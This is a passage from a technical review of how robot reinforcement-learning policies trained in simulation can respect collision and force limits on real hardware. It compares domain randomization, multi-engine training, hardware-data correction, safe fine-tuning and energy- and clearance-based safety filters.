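When our link stops dead against the shelf, for example, a rigid engine computes five times as much force with 1 ms steps as with 5 ms steps. Randomizing friction and mass won't reveal this dependence on the time step. SPiDR wouldn't detect it either, even if the designer varied the time step, because the link stops in both cases and the predicted next states are almost identical. A designer could catch this error by measuring disagreement about the cost as well as the next state, but only if the simulators use different time steps, and none of these studies tests the idea.

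Wide parameter ranges can make up for some structural errors. Acosta and colleagues adjusted friction, stiffness and damping in three engines to reproduce real tosses of a plastic cube onto a table. A tilt test gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the best-fitting values were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. The cube and table were the same each time, so the fitted values probably compensate in part for other errors in the engines. A designer who measured the friction and randomized it by 50 percent either way would cover 0.09 to 0.27, which excludes Bullet's best-fitting value.

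This compensation has limits. Lowering the friction coefficient can correct the four-sided pyramid for a slide toward one of its corners, but it then makes friction along the axes too low. Widening a parameter's range doesn't always help either. As and colleagues gradually widened the range of a simulated race car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but policies trained with ordinary domain randomization still broke the limit in a more detailed simulator.

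That simulator included tire forces, which the training simulator lacked. SPiDR was the only method that met the limit in this test, so penalizing disagreement can sometimes protect against a structural error. It probably worked here because fast driving both made the training simulators disagree and made the missing tire forces matter, so penalizing disagreement also reduced the effect of the missing forces. The two time steps show that we can't count on such a coincidence for contact.

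### Random forces

One reply to the objection is to disturb the simulation without specifying which parameter is wrong. Random force injection leaves the physical parameters fixed and adds a random push to every joint or moving object at each time step. The pushes average zero, and the designer chooses only their maximum size. Valassakis and colleagues had 7 to 13 numbers to tune, which took a few hours instead of several days.

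They compared it with domain randomization on the real Sawyer arm, as part of a study with 469 real trials. The arm had to reach a point, push a small block to a target, or tilt a plate so that the block slid to a target. These are the results for policies that acted only on the latest observation:

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Block fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
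| Domain randomization | 13 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Random forces | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Valassakis and colleagues conclude that random forces work at least as well as domain randomization when there is little time for tuning. They caution that no method was best on every measure and that more tuning might have helped domain randomization. Later work on humanoid robots mostly supports their conclusion. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) describes random forces as less common than domain randomization but comparable in performance and simpler to tune. *HiLo* (2025) combines random forces with action delays and a random joint torque offset that stays constant for a whole run. The offset is useful because a structural error tends to push in the same direction every time, whereas forces that change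 at every step largely cancel out.

Random pushes clearly help a policy learn to avoid collisions. If the policy moves the arm past a shelf with 5 mm to spare, a push will sometimes knock the arm into the shelf, so the policy learns to leave more room. But the pushes don't correct errors in how severe the simulated collision is. If the engine computes a force of 100 newtons for a bump at 0.5 m/s, it computes the same force whether the policy chose that speed or a push caused it.

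### Training across engines

The more direct approach is to vary the equations as well, by training in several physics engines at once. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *PolySim* that randomized versions of one simulator all stay close to the original, because its contact solver and integration method never change. Their program runs Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis in parallel and trains one policy on the combined experience. It matches friction, contact settings and time steps across the engines as closely as possible, so most remaining differences come from the engines themselves.

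One study trained a simulated humanoid to imitate 14 human motions, then tested it in MuJoCo, a physics engine not used in training. An attempt failed if the body's average position error exceeded half a metre. Policies trained only in Isaac Gym succeeded in 50 percent of attempts, those trained only in Genesis in 12 percent, and those trained only in Isaac Sim in 4 percent. Policies trained in all three succeeded in 56 percent.

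The headline gain of 53 percentage points is relative to the weakest of these engines. The gain over Isaac Gym alone was only 6 points. Adding engines doesn't reliably improve results, since the combination of Isaac Sim and Genesis reached just 10 percent. The most favorable comparison with ordinary domain randomization covers only one motion. On that motion, policies trained with randomized parameters in either Isaac simulator succeeded in 10 percent of attempts in MuJoCo, while policies trained in all three engines succeeded in 100 percent.

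Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of engines has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single engine. The proof assumes that reality is closer to some mixture of the engines than to any one of them, and it uses the best possible mixture, which nobody can identify without real data. The first assumption can easily fail for contact forces. If three engines give 100, 150 and 200 newtons for a bump that really produces 1,000, every mixture gives between 100 and 200, and none is better than the third engine alone. Engines can also share errors. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, and Genesis uses MuJoCo's way of softening contacts.

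Each round of training took 5.0 seconds with all three engines, compared with 4.7 seconds with Genesis alone and 2.1 with Isaac Gym alone. The team also ran policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and reports that all of them worked, but gives no success rates or errors. Those policies used both randomized parameters and several engines, so the demonstration doesn't show how much each contributed. No experiment measured a collision cost.

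### Ranges so wide that the policy turns timid

A designer can widen the range of simulated conditions to make it more likely to cover the real ones, but the policy may then fail at its task. In the sliding task, the policy trained with domain randomization succeeded 40 percent of the time in simulation. On the real arm, it never dropped the block, but it never got the block to the target either. Measured only by dropped blocks, it would have looked like the best policy in the study.

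Under a worst-case limit of 150 newtons, a wider range of possible contact stiffnesses can force our link to move more slowly. Its maximum speed at contact is $150/\sqrt{km}$. If the designer knows that the stiffness is 20,000 N/m, the link can arrive at 0.75 m/s. If the stiffness could be anything up to 2,000,000 N/m, the link must slow to 0.075 m/s wherever it might touch something, even though most shelves may be soft. An average limit would allow a higher speed, but the link could then exceed 150 newtons on the stiff shelves.

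*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), a study with a Laikago four-legged robot, found randomization "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings and recommended randomizing only the parameters that matter. Which parameters matter depends on the quantity being limited. For a force limit, they include stiffness and damping, which designers seldom vary. Measuring these two can do more than any training method to reduce excess caution. With a soft pad of known stiffness (20,000 N/m) on the link, the force limit again allows about 0.75 m/s in the worst case over the same range of shelves.

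## The case for correcting the policy with hardware data

As long as the shelf's stiffness is unknown, our 2 kg link has to slow to 0.075 m/s to be sure of staying under 150 newtons. A single measured bump would remove most of this uncertainty. Suppose the link hits the shelf at 0.5 m/s and a sensor records a peak of 400 newtons. The spring formula then gives

$$k = \frac{f_{\max}^2}{m v^2} = \frac{400^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} = 320{,}000 \text{ N/m}.$$

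With this stiffness, the link can make contact at up to 0.19 m/s, two and a half times the previous maximum, and still meet the limit.

A third group of researchers argues that training needs at least some hardware data, because only the real robot shows how it collides. A real collision reflects both the true parameters and the true physics, even if nobody can write it down.

Training under constraints in simulation also doesn't guarantee that a real robot will respect them. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a policy from a safe-learning method on a real H1 humanoid and counted about ten constraint violations per second. The constraints covered joint positions, speeds and torques as well as collisions, so many of these violations may not have been collisions.

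Designers can use hardware data to correct the simulator, train the policy further, or decide whether a new policy should run.

### Correcting simulated collisions with real ones

In *CLASH*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) correct the simulation only at the moment of impact. They first simulate 100,000 collisions between two objects in MuJoCo, with random speeds, impact points, friction coefficients and damping ratios. A small neural network $f_\theta$ learns to predict the motion after a collision, $S_{\text{post}}$, from the motion before it, $S_{\text{pre}}$, and the contact parameters $P$. At this stage the network imitates MuJoCo, including its errors.

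The next step uses $N$ real collisions. The program freezes the network and searches for the parameters that best explain them:

$$P_{\text{real}} = \arg\min_P \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert f_\theta(S_{\text{pre},i}, P) - S_{\text{post},i} \big\rVert^2.$$

This deals with parametric error. To reduce structural error, the program then holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the network, but only for ten small steps, so that the network doesn't memorise the few real examples. The simulator then uses the network for collisions between the two objects and MuJoCo for everything else.

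He and colleagues needed only ten real collisions per setup. A Franka arm struck small blocks while 16 cameras tracked their motion, and the team kept another 100 collisions for testing. They compared CLASH with MuJoCo, whose parameters they also fitted to real data, and with a network trained on the ten real collisions alone. The table gives the share of test collisions each method predicted to within 10 percent. It also shows how far, on average, a real block stopped from its target when the team planned the strike in each simulator.

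| | Half-cylinder | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted within 10%: MuJoCo | 64% | 50% | 49% |
| Predicted within 10%: real data only | 42% | 42% | 36% |
| Predicted within 10%: CLASH | 76% | 55% | 54% |
| Distance from target: MuJoCo | 24.5 mm | 22.2 mm | 25.1 mm |
| Distance from target: real data only | 36.3 mm | 24.3 mm | 30.3 mm |
| Distance from target: CLASH | 15.9 mm | 16.3 mm | 18.5 mm |

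The network trained only on real data did worse than MuJoCo in every column, so an inaccurate simulator is still a useful starting point. CLASH clearly improved predictions for the half-cylinder, but the gain for the other two shapes was only five percentage points and could partly be luck. It barely changed the error in the square's final orientation, about 1.25 radians, and slightly increased the triangle's. He and colleagues suspect that the simulator incorrectly models the friction that resists twisting.

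The correction made a bigger difference to a learned policy. The team trained one policy in MuJoCo and another in the corrected simulator to move a half-cylinder along a route by striking it repeatedly, and penalised both for knocking it out of a marked area. Across three routes on the real robot, the MuJoCo policy completed 7 of 30 attempts and the corrected-simulator policy completed 18.

CLASH should help with collision costs that depend on where objects end up, such as whether a jar slides into a glass. It doesn't help with a limit on peak force, because the network predicts velocities. A designer could calculate the impulse from the change in velocity, but a soft bump and a stiff one can have the same impulse and very different peak forces. The method also needs a separate network for each pair of shapes, so modeling a full cupboard would be a lot of work.

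*ConCent* represents objects as clusters of spheres and does not require deliberate impacts. A depth camera records one demonstration of the task, and software tracks points on the moving object. The method replays the recorded robot actions in simulation and measures how far the simulated points are from the tracked ones. It shifts the spheres near the observed contacts at random, keeps the arrangements that match best, and repeats. Finally, it records which spheres touched at each stage of the replay and rewards the policy for reproducing those contacts.

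The test task was to insert a 40 mm block into a 42 mm hole. Fitting the spheres reduced the average position error in the replay from 13.1 to 9.1 mm. On the real robot, the full method succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts. The number of successes fell to 10 when a hand-designed reward replaced the contact reward, to 4 without the fitted spheres, and to 6 without either the contact reward or the fitted spheres. Rewarding the policy for reproducing contacts apparently helps only if the simulated contacts are roughly right.

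The simulator was still far from exact, since the remaining error of 9.1 mm is several times the clearance around the block. The program also matches motion but not force, so a shifted surface may compensate for incorrect friction or stiffness, much as the fitted friction coefficients probably did in Acosta's cube tosses. Successful demonstrations contain few of the collisions that a cost limit is supposed to prevent.

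### Further training on the robot

Fine-tuning, which continues the policy's training on the robot itself, doesn't require a corrected simulator, but it can make the policy worse. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a Franka arm, a four-legged Go1 and a small race car. It found that a standard learning algorithm with common default settings can make the policy unlearn what it learned in simulation.

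The trouble starts in the critic, a second network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. After training in simulation, the critic overrates some actions on the real robot. The policy shifts toward those actions and takes the robot into situations where the critic is even less accurate, so the next update is worse. As and colleagues show that, for small errors, the resulting distortion of a policy update is at most proportional to

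$$\beta\, q^{M}\, \lVert e \rVert.$$

Here $e$ is the critic's error, $\beta$ is the size of the policy's learning steps, and $M$ is the number of critic updates before each change to the policy. The factor $q$, which is less than 1, is the share of the error that remains after each critic update. If $q = 0.9$, 12 percent of the error remains after twenty updates. The team therefore recommends changing the policy less often and in smaller steps, and keeping earlier data in the training set.

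These experiments had a reward but no cost limit. With a limit, the same process could undo caution that the policy learned in simulation. If the critic that estimates future cost was trained on simulated shelves that were too soft, it would underestimate the cost of a hard bump, and the policy would gradually shift toward bumping the shelves.

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, fine-tuned a policy under a cost limit on a real KUKA iiwa arm. Their algorithm compares the cost with the limit before each update. If the cost is clearly above the limit, the update only tries to reduce cost, and if it is clearly below, the update only tries to increase reward. In a band around the limit, the update does both. Let $g_r$ be the change to the policy that raises reward fastest and $g_c$ the change that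 lowers cost fastest. If they conflict, the algorithm removes the part of $g_r$ that works against $g_c$,

$$g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}\, g_c,$$

does the same to $g_c$ with the roles swapped, and combines the two. In simulation, the default limit was 0.12 and the band extended 0.03 to either side. On the real arm, the team tightened the limit to a tenth of its value in simulation, to discourage risky exploration.

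To stop the policy from forgetting what it learned in simulation, Josifovski's team added a penalty on changes to its network:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\rho_i - \tilde\rho_i)^2.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the current value of a network weight, $\tilde\rho_i$ is its value at the end of simulated training, and $F_i$ measures how strongly that weight influenced the policy's actions in simulation. Weights that had little influence can change freely.

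In the first experiment, the arm had to reach a target using two joints, with a cost if either joint turned past a safety limit. When the team fine-tuned for reward alone, the arm sped up, overshot the target and ran into the joint limits, and further training didn't correct this. With the cost included, the policy stayed within the simulation limit on average and adapted to the stricter one. It did so by slowing down near the target or staying away from it. The penalty on changes to the policy slowed this adaptation but kept the policy working on targets it wasn't currently practising.

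The second experiment included collisions. The arm had to grasp a 5 cm box on a stand without hitting the stand or reaching a joint limit. A collision stopped the arm and incurred a penalty of 100. The arm practised for 100 runs of up to 20 seconds, or about half an hour of motion. These are the results on the real arm:

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.126 ± 0.055 | 0.154 ± 0.022 |
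| Average cost per step | 0.1 | 0 |
| Successful grasps | 20% | 60% |

After practice, the arm grasped more often and no longer incurred any cost, which is encouraging, but the experiment was small. The team trained with five random seeds, and all the success rates are multiples of 20 percent, so each may come from only five grasps. The box also stayed in one position during practice. The costs in the table come from tests before and after practice, so they don't show how many collisions the arm had while learning. The penalty was the same for a light touch as for a violent impact, so the experiment provides no evidence about force limits.

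### Testing a new policy on an old policy's data

A designer can also use hardware data to approve or reject a policy. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, mention two earlier methods that put a safeguard between simulation and full deployment. SafeAPT (2022) searched cautiously on the real system to choose among policies trained in simulation. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real (2023) added a more realistic intermediate environment and a learned shield. Tangri and Calliess's own method, Dejavu, tests a new policy before that policy acts on the real robot.

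Dejavu needs logged actions and costs from a safe policy already running on the robot. Suppose this policy takes a wide route around the shelf 80 percent of the time, with a cost of 0, and a short route past the shelf's edge 20 percent of the time, with a cost of 10. Its average cost is 2. A new policy from simulation would take each route half the time. Dejavu multiplies each logged cost by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which is 2.5 for the short route. The reweighted average is $0.2 \times 2.5 \times 10 = 5$, which is exactly the average cost the new policy would have on the real shelf.

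In a longer task, the policy makes a choice at every time step, so Dejavu multiplies the ratios up to that step. The product can become enormous. If every logged action were just 1 percent more likely under the new policy, the weight after 1,000 steps would be about 21,000. Dejavu therefore caps the weights. For one logged run it computes

$$X = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \min\!\big(\rho_{0:t},\, \rho_{\max}\big)\, c_t,$$

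where $\rho_{0:t}$ is the product of the ratios up to step $t$ and $\rho_{\max}$ is the cap. Training in simulation also penalises the new policy for straying far from the old one, which keeps the weights close to 1.

The average of $X$ over a few runs could be low by luck, so Dejavu uses a statistical test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every run that the new policy's cost is below the limit. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by

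$$1 + \lambda\,(m - Y),$$

where $Y$ is the run's reweighted cost and $m$ is the limit, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the true cost is at or above the limit, the odds are against the gambler or at best even, and the probability that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, Dejavu approves the policy once the gambler has 20 units.

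The designer can check the result as often as they like without weakening the guarantee. To cover a series of policies, Dejavu divides a fixed total probability of error among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of it, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the total. The guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator is bad, its policies just fail the test or need more data to pass.

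The guarantee also requires that the first policy is safe, that costs have a known maximum, and that nobody uses the current policy's logged runs to train or choose the new one. The runs must be independent, and the real system must not change. The true weights must never exceed the cap, because capping a weight makes the estimated cost too low.

This last assumption didn't hold in Tangri and Calliess's own experiments. If it had, the capped weights would have averaged 1, but they averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three benchmarks. By their worst-case formula, losing 20 percent of the weight at every step could leave a cost of up to 20 uncounted, on a benchmark where the limit was 5.

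None of the three benchmarks involves hardware. One is a simulated runner with a speed limit, another is a simulated robot that must stay out of hazard zones, and the third is a 4 × 4 grid with icy tiles. The "real" system in each is a second simulation with altered settings, such as stronger motors. None of the benchmarks' cost functions depends on a contact force.

In 20 repetitions of each benchmark, Dejavu kept the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy within the allowed 10 percent. It also earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. One of these was SPiDR, whose penalty weight Tangri and Calliess had to tune in each "real" environment. Constrained Policy Optimization, trained directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit.

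Dejavu needs a great deal of data. On average, a test needs at least

$$2 \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{\Gamma}{s}$$

runs, where $s$ is the new policy's margin below the limit and $\Gamma$ is the difference between the largest possible value of $X$ and the limit. For the simulated runner, $\Gamma$ is about 267. A policy 2 below the limit would need at least 800 runs of 1,000 steps if $\alpha = 0.05$. Over its whole series of tests on this benchmark, Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million steps. At 50 steps a second, a real robot would take 53 hours to collect them.

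The robot can collect this data during normal work under a policy that is already safe, so the test adds no risk. A fleet of 100 nearly identical robots could collect it in about half an hour. However, a careful policy produces data mainly about careful behavior. If the old policy always passes the shelf slowly, we can't learn what happens when the arm passes quickly by reweighting its logs.

### Gathering data on hard collisions

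The most serious objection to this approach is that the robot has to collide hard with things to provide the measurements. *Bresa* (2025), a method for learning contact-rich tasks safely, used 50,000 recorded time steps to prepare for training, and 6,034 of them violated a constraint. Even its three best training runs averaged 148 violations over 500 attempts at a simulated maze. That many violations might break a real arm or the shelf. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), which learns to assemble industrial connectors on a real UR3e arm, protects the hardware by lowering the force the policy may command as soon as the arm touches something. This also keeps the most severe collisions out of the data.

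A designer could instead extrapolate from gentle collisions, but the result depends on the contact model. Suppose the force peaks at 40 newtons when the link touches the shelf at 0.05 m/s. If the contact acts like a simple spring, the peak at 0.5 m/s is 400 newtons. But a rounded link gets stiffer as it presses in, because the contact area grows. In Heinrich Hertz's theory of elastic contact, the peak force then increases as the 1.2 power of speed, which gives about 630 newtons. The bump would therefore exceed a 500-newton limit under Hertz's model but not under the spring model. A designer also can't learn from gentle collisions at what speed a jar tips over or a shelf comes off its brackets.

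Hard impacts are less of a problem on a test bench, because nothing valuable gets broken. A designer can strike a sample shelf with a spare link, much as He and colleagues struck loose blocks. This works well for a factory cell with known parts, but in someone's home the actual shelf may not resemble the sample.

Another option is to make the policy gentler in simulation before it touches anything real. *CADRE*, a method for catching falling objects with a robot hand, takes this approach. *CADRE* (2025) describes direct deployment of the original policies as unsafe, partly because larger forces usually produce faster movements, which magnify modelling errors. Before the hardware tests, the policy therefore trained for another 7,000 rounds in simulation with a reward for each fingertip that touched the object,

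$$\exp\!\big(-\max(\lVert f_i \rVert - f_{\min},\, 0)\big),$$

which shrinks as the fingertip's force $f_i$ rises above a threshold $f_{\min}$. Such training can make the first real contacts milder, though it still relies on the simulator's forces to tell which contacts are mild.

Hardware data is also limited by the robot's sensors. Suppose a force sensor averages its readings over 10 ms. Our soft bump, which peaks at 100 newtons and lasts 31 ms, would register as about 96 newtons. The stiff bump peaks at 1,000 newtons but lasts only 3.1 ms, so it would register as about 200. A policy fine-tuned on these readings would treat the stiff bump as about twice as bad as the soft one, though its peak force is ten times as high. A sensor at the wrist also won't register a bump at the elbow. Fine-tuning can correct a policy for a force limit only if the sensors are fast enough and in the right places.

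Some policies may not need hardware data in training. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) reports tests of simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm with a force sensor. A controller limited the energy the arm could put into its surroundings. Each of three policies trained with this restriction completed a maze three times without fine-tuning and without exceeding its force or energy limits. A policy trained without the restriction pushed too hard at a turn and failed in one of its three runs. Three runs per policy is a very small sample. A policy that breaks its limit in a third of runs would still have about a 30 percent chance of completing three without a violation.

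## The case for costs that do not depend on simulated force

In the earlier comparison of a soft and a stiff shelf, the peak force differed by a factor of ten, but the link hit both shelves at 0.5 m/s. A physics engine computes that speed before the bodies touch, so the contact model doesn't affect it. For an arm bolted to a table, the same is true of the joint angles and the distance to the shelf. (A walking robot's position always depends on the contact at its feet.) A fourth group of researchers therefore sets limits on distance, speed and joint position, and leaves simulated force out of the cost.

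A real arm's controller can calculate the arm's speed and clearance from its joint angles and a map of its surroundings, so it can enforce the limit many times a second instead of relying on what the policy learned. SPiDR's two hardware successes, on the race car and the four-legged robot, also used costs based on position, speed or joint angle.

### Keeping a distance

A clearance cost penalizes a robot for coming closer to an obstacle than a set safety margin. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) surround an arm's tool with an imaginary box and assign a cost of 1 to every step in which any of the box's eight corners is within 25 mm of an obstacle. Separate costs apply when the arm's body collides, when the tool exceeds 0.5 m/s and when a joint exceeds 80 percent of its top speed.

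In simulated tests of 50 trials each, the arm never hit a fixed obstacle. It collided in 6 percent of trials when the obstacle moved at 0.2 m/s and in 36 percent at 0.4 m/s. A classical method that knew the obstacle's exact position still collided in 18 percent of the faster trials, so better cameras would probably solve only part of the problem. The corner check can also miss an obstacle. If the box is 15 cm wide, a pole 5 cm thick can enter the middle of one side while staying 5 cm from every corner.

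The margin has to cover the robot's stopping distance as well as errors in the map. A link that moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts after 20 ms and brakes at 5 m/s² travels 35 mm before it stops. At 0.1 m/s, it travels 3 mm.

### How a speed limit bounds the energy of an impact

A link of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has kinetic energy $\tfrac12 mv^2$. Our 2 kg link at 0.5 m/s therefore has 0.25 joules, whatever contact model the engine uses.

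To turn this energy into a force, we still need a stiffness. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them. The force peaks when both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the spring has stored

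$$E = \frac12\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2.$$

A spring that stores energy $E$ exerts a force of $\sqrt{2kE}$, so the force stays below $F_{\max}$ if

$$v \le F_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}\right)}.$$

The specification treats a forearm as a mass of 2 kg. If our link hits a forearm that is free to move, half of the 0.25 joules goes into compressing the tissue, but all of it does if the forearm is trapped against a wall.

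The stiffness here is a measurable property of real skin or a real shelf, not a setting in the physics engine. Many of these measurements already exist for people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer et al., 2024) compiles energy limits for different body parts and robot shapes. The last column of the table gives the corresponding speed for our 2 kg link.

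| Contact | Energy limit | Speed limit at 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, blunt surface | 0.49 J | 0.70 m/s |
| Hand free to move, edge | 0.375 J | 0.61 m/s |
| Face, blunt surface | 0.11 J | 0.33 m/s |
| Hand trapped, edge | 0.02 J | 0.14 m/s |

A single energy limit for all contacts would be either dangerous or very restrictive, because the effect of a contact also depends on the object's shape. A small contact area concentrates the force. Zanella and colleagues point out that a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different effects.

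The mass in the formula is also hard to determine, because how much of the arm's mass takes part in a collision depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the impact. The ISO/TS 15066 estimate is half the total moving mass plus the payload, which Zanella and colleagues describe as often too cautious but unsafe in some poses. A fixed speed limit can also fail. At 0.25 m/s, which is safe under a related standard, a robot with an effective mass of 20 kg has 0.625 joules of kinetic energy, which exceeds the limit for a hand.

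Energy limits let a robot work much faster near people than a ban on contact would. In each control cycle, Thumm and colleagues' program plans the next small movement, followed by a braking manoeuvre. It calculates everywhere a nearby person could reach in that time, checks whether the robot could trap a body part, and compares the robot's energy with the relevant limit. If the plan fails the check, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

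The team tested this in simulation with recordings of six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks. With energy limits, the robot covered 93 percent of the path it would have covered without safeguards. It covered 59 percent when it had to stop before any possible contact, and 39 percent when it never exceeded 0.25 m/s. The safety guarantee requires a system that tracks the person's pose to within a known error.

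*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts a simpler energy limit on a real UR3e arm that takes small objects from a person's hand. A filter between the policy and the motors slows the arm whenever its kinetic energy would exceed 0.30 joules, which limits a moving mass of 0.93 kg to about 0.8 m/s. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the measured force stayed below 10 newtons.

Mulkana and colleagues also claim that the filter guarantees a force below 50 newtons, but an energy limit alone can't do that. If the hand can't move, a contact with 0.30 joules of energy keeps the force below 50 newtons only if the contact stiffness is below about 4,200 N/m. The policy may largely explain the low forces, since its median peak force in simulation was already below 10 newtons. It learned to make gentle contact from a reward based on simulated force.

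A limit outside the policy is also easy to change. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a report on a factory deployment, gives a peak energy of 0.295 joules, which is below Thumm's limit for blunt contact with a hand. The operators can reduce this energy by lowering the speed limit in the motor controller, without retraining the safety monitor.

### The constraint manifold

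In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) aim to prevent violations during training as well, by restricting the policy's available motions from the start.

The designer writes each limit as $k(s) \le 0$, where $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings. For a clearance limit, $k$ is the margin minus the gap. The method then adds a variable $\mu$, called the slack, such that

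$$k(s) + \mu = 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0.$$

For clearance, the slack is the distance left before the link reaches the margin. All combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The directions that run along the surface at a given point make up its tangent space, and the policy can choose only among these. The command sent to the robot has three parts:

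$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}} + a_{\text{err}} + B(s)\,a.$$

The matrix $B(s)$ turns the policy's action $a$ into motion along the surface. The drift term compensates for changes the policy doesn't cause, such as an obstacle moving closer, and the error term brings the robot back if a disturbance pushes it past the limit.

In a simple version, the maximum rate at which the slack can shrink is proportional to its size, so the link slows down as it approaches the margin. If the link's speed towards the shelf is limited to twice the remaining distance per second, it can approach at 0.5 m/s with 250 mm left but only at 0.05 m/s with 25 mm left. It can still move quickly along the shelf.

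Liu and colleagues tested the method on a KUKA arm that plays air hockey. The limits covered joint angles, the height of the arm's tip above the table, and the distance to the table's edges. A policy trained in simulation scored in 87 percent of simulated attempts but only 12 percent of attempts on the real robot. After 3,000 practice attempts on hardware, which took about 24 hours, it scored in 71 percent. The largest violation of any limit in the hardware evaluations was close to zero, even though the policy got worse before it improved.

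Some of the best evidence for limits on position comes from a robot arm trained in simulation to hit a puck. The simulator was too inaccurate for the arm to learn to hit the puck well, but the position limits held on the real robot because enforcing them doesn't require predicting how the puck bounces.

The method needs a good model of the robot's motion. In simulation with an accurate model, the robot broke a limit in 0.1 percent of training episodes, mainly because the controller updated only 50 times a second and didn't follow commands perfectly. Violations generally became more common when the model overestimated how fast the joints could move. The method has more difficulty with moving obstacles. In a simple simulation with ten fast obstacles moving in a fixed pattern, the robot reached its target without a collision in 87 percent of runs when it knew their exact speeds, and in 58 percent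 when it estimated the speeds from noisy positions.

Designers can add the same layer to a policy that somebody else trained. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) added it to π0, a large general-purpose robot policy, on a real Franka arm. Without the layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With it, all trajectories were safe, and the average task took 25 seconds instead of 23. The success rate fell somewhat in the most cluttered task. The researchers themselves drew the boxes around the obstacles, so the experiment doesn't show how safe the arm would be if it had to find the obstacles itself.

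Computing power isn't a serious obstacle. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a related filter that changes the policy's command as little as possible while keeping the robot within its limits. The filter handled more than 400 clearance limits at once while updating the motor torques 1,000 times a second.

### Controllers that cap the push

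A speed limit bounds the energy an arm brings to a collision, but the motors can keep pushing after contact begins. If they push our link towards the soft shelf with a constant 50 newtons, the contact force in the 0.5 m/s bump peaks at 162 newtons instead of 100.

Many arms use an impedance controller, which pulls the gripper towards a target as if a damped spring connected the two. If the spring's stiffness is 1,000 N/m and the policy places the target 100 mm inside the shelf, the arm ends up pushing on the shelf with 100 newtons. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, limits how far the target can be from the gripper during contact. At the same stiffness, a limit of 10 mm would cap the steady push at 10 newtons.

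A softer spring would also reduce the force, but it makes the arm less accurate, according to *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). With 5 N of friction resisting the arm, a spring of 1,000 N/m leaves it up to 5 mm from its target, and one of 200 N/m leaves it up to 25 mm away.

Other controllers limit force directly. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports a controller that held limits of 5 and 10 newtons with stiffness settings from 500 to 2,500 N/m. In *Contact Harness* (2026), once the measured force passes a threshold, the controller ignores the part of a command that points into the surface but still carries out the part along the surface.

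None of these controllers can do much about the first instant of a hard impact. On the stiff shelf, our link's force peaks about 1.6 ms after first touch, so a controller running at 1,000 updates per second has time for one or two corrections before the peak. Thumm and colleagues also note that detecting contact and then stopping is too slow to prevent the initial spike. A designer therefore needs a speed limit for the impact and a force cap for the push that follows.

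### When the task requires contact

A robot can't insert a plug, wipe a table, grasp a jar or walk without touching something. A clearance limit makes even putting the jar back on the shelf difficult. While the arm carries the jar, the planner should treat the jar as part of the robot so that it doesn't hit anything. But *Synergizing Efficiency and Reliability for Continuous Mobile Manipulation* (2026) points out that setting the jar down then counts as a collision with the shelf, so the arm can't reach the position it needs.

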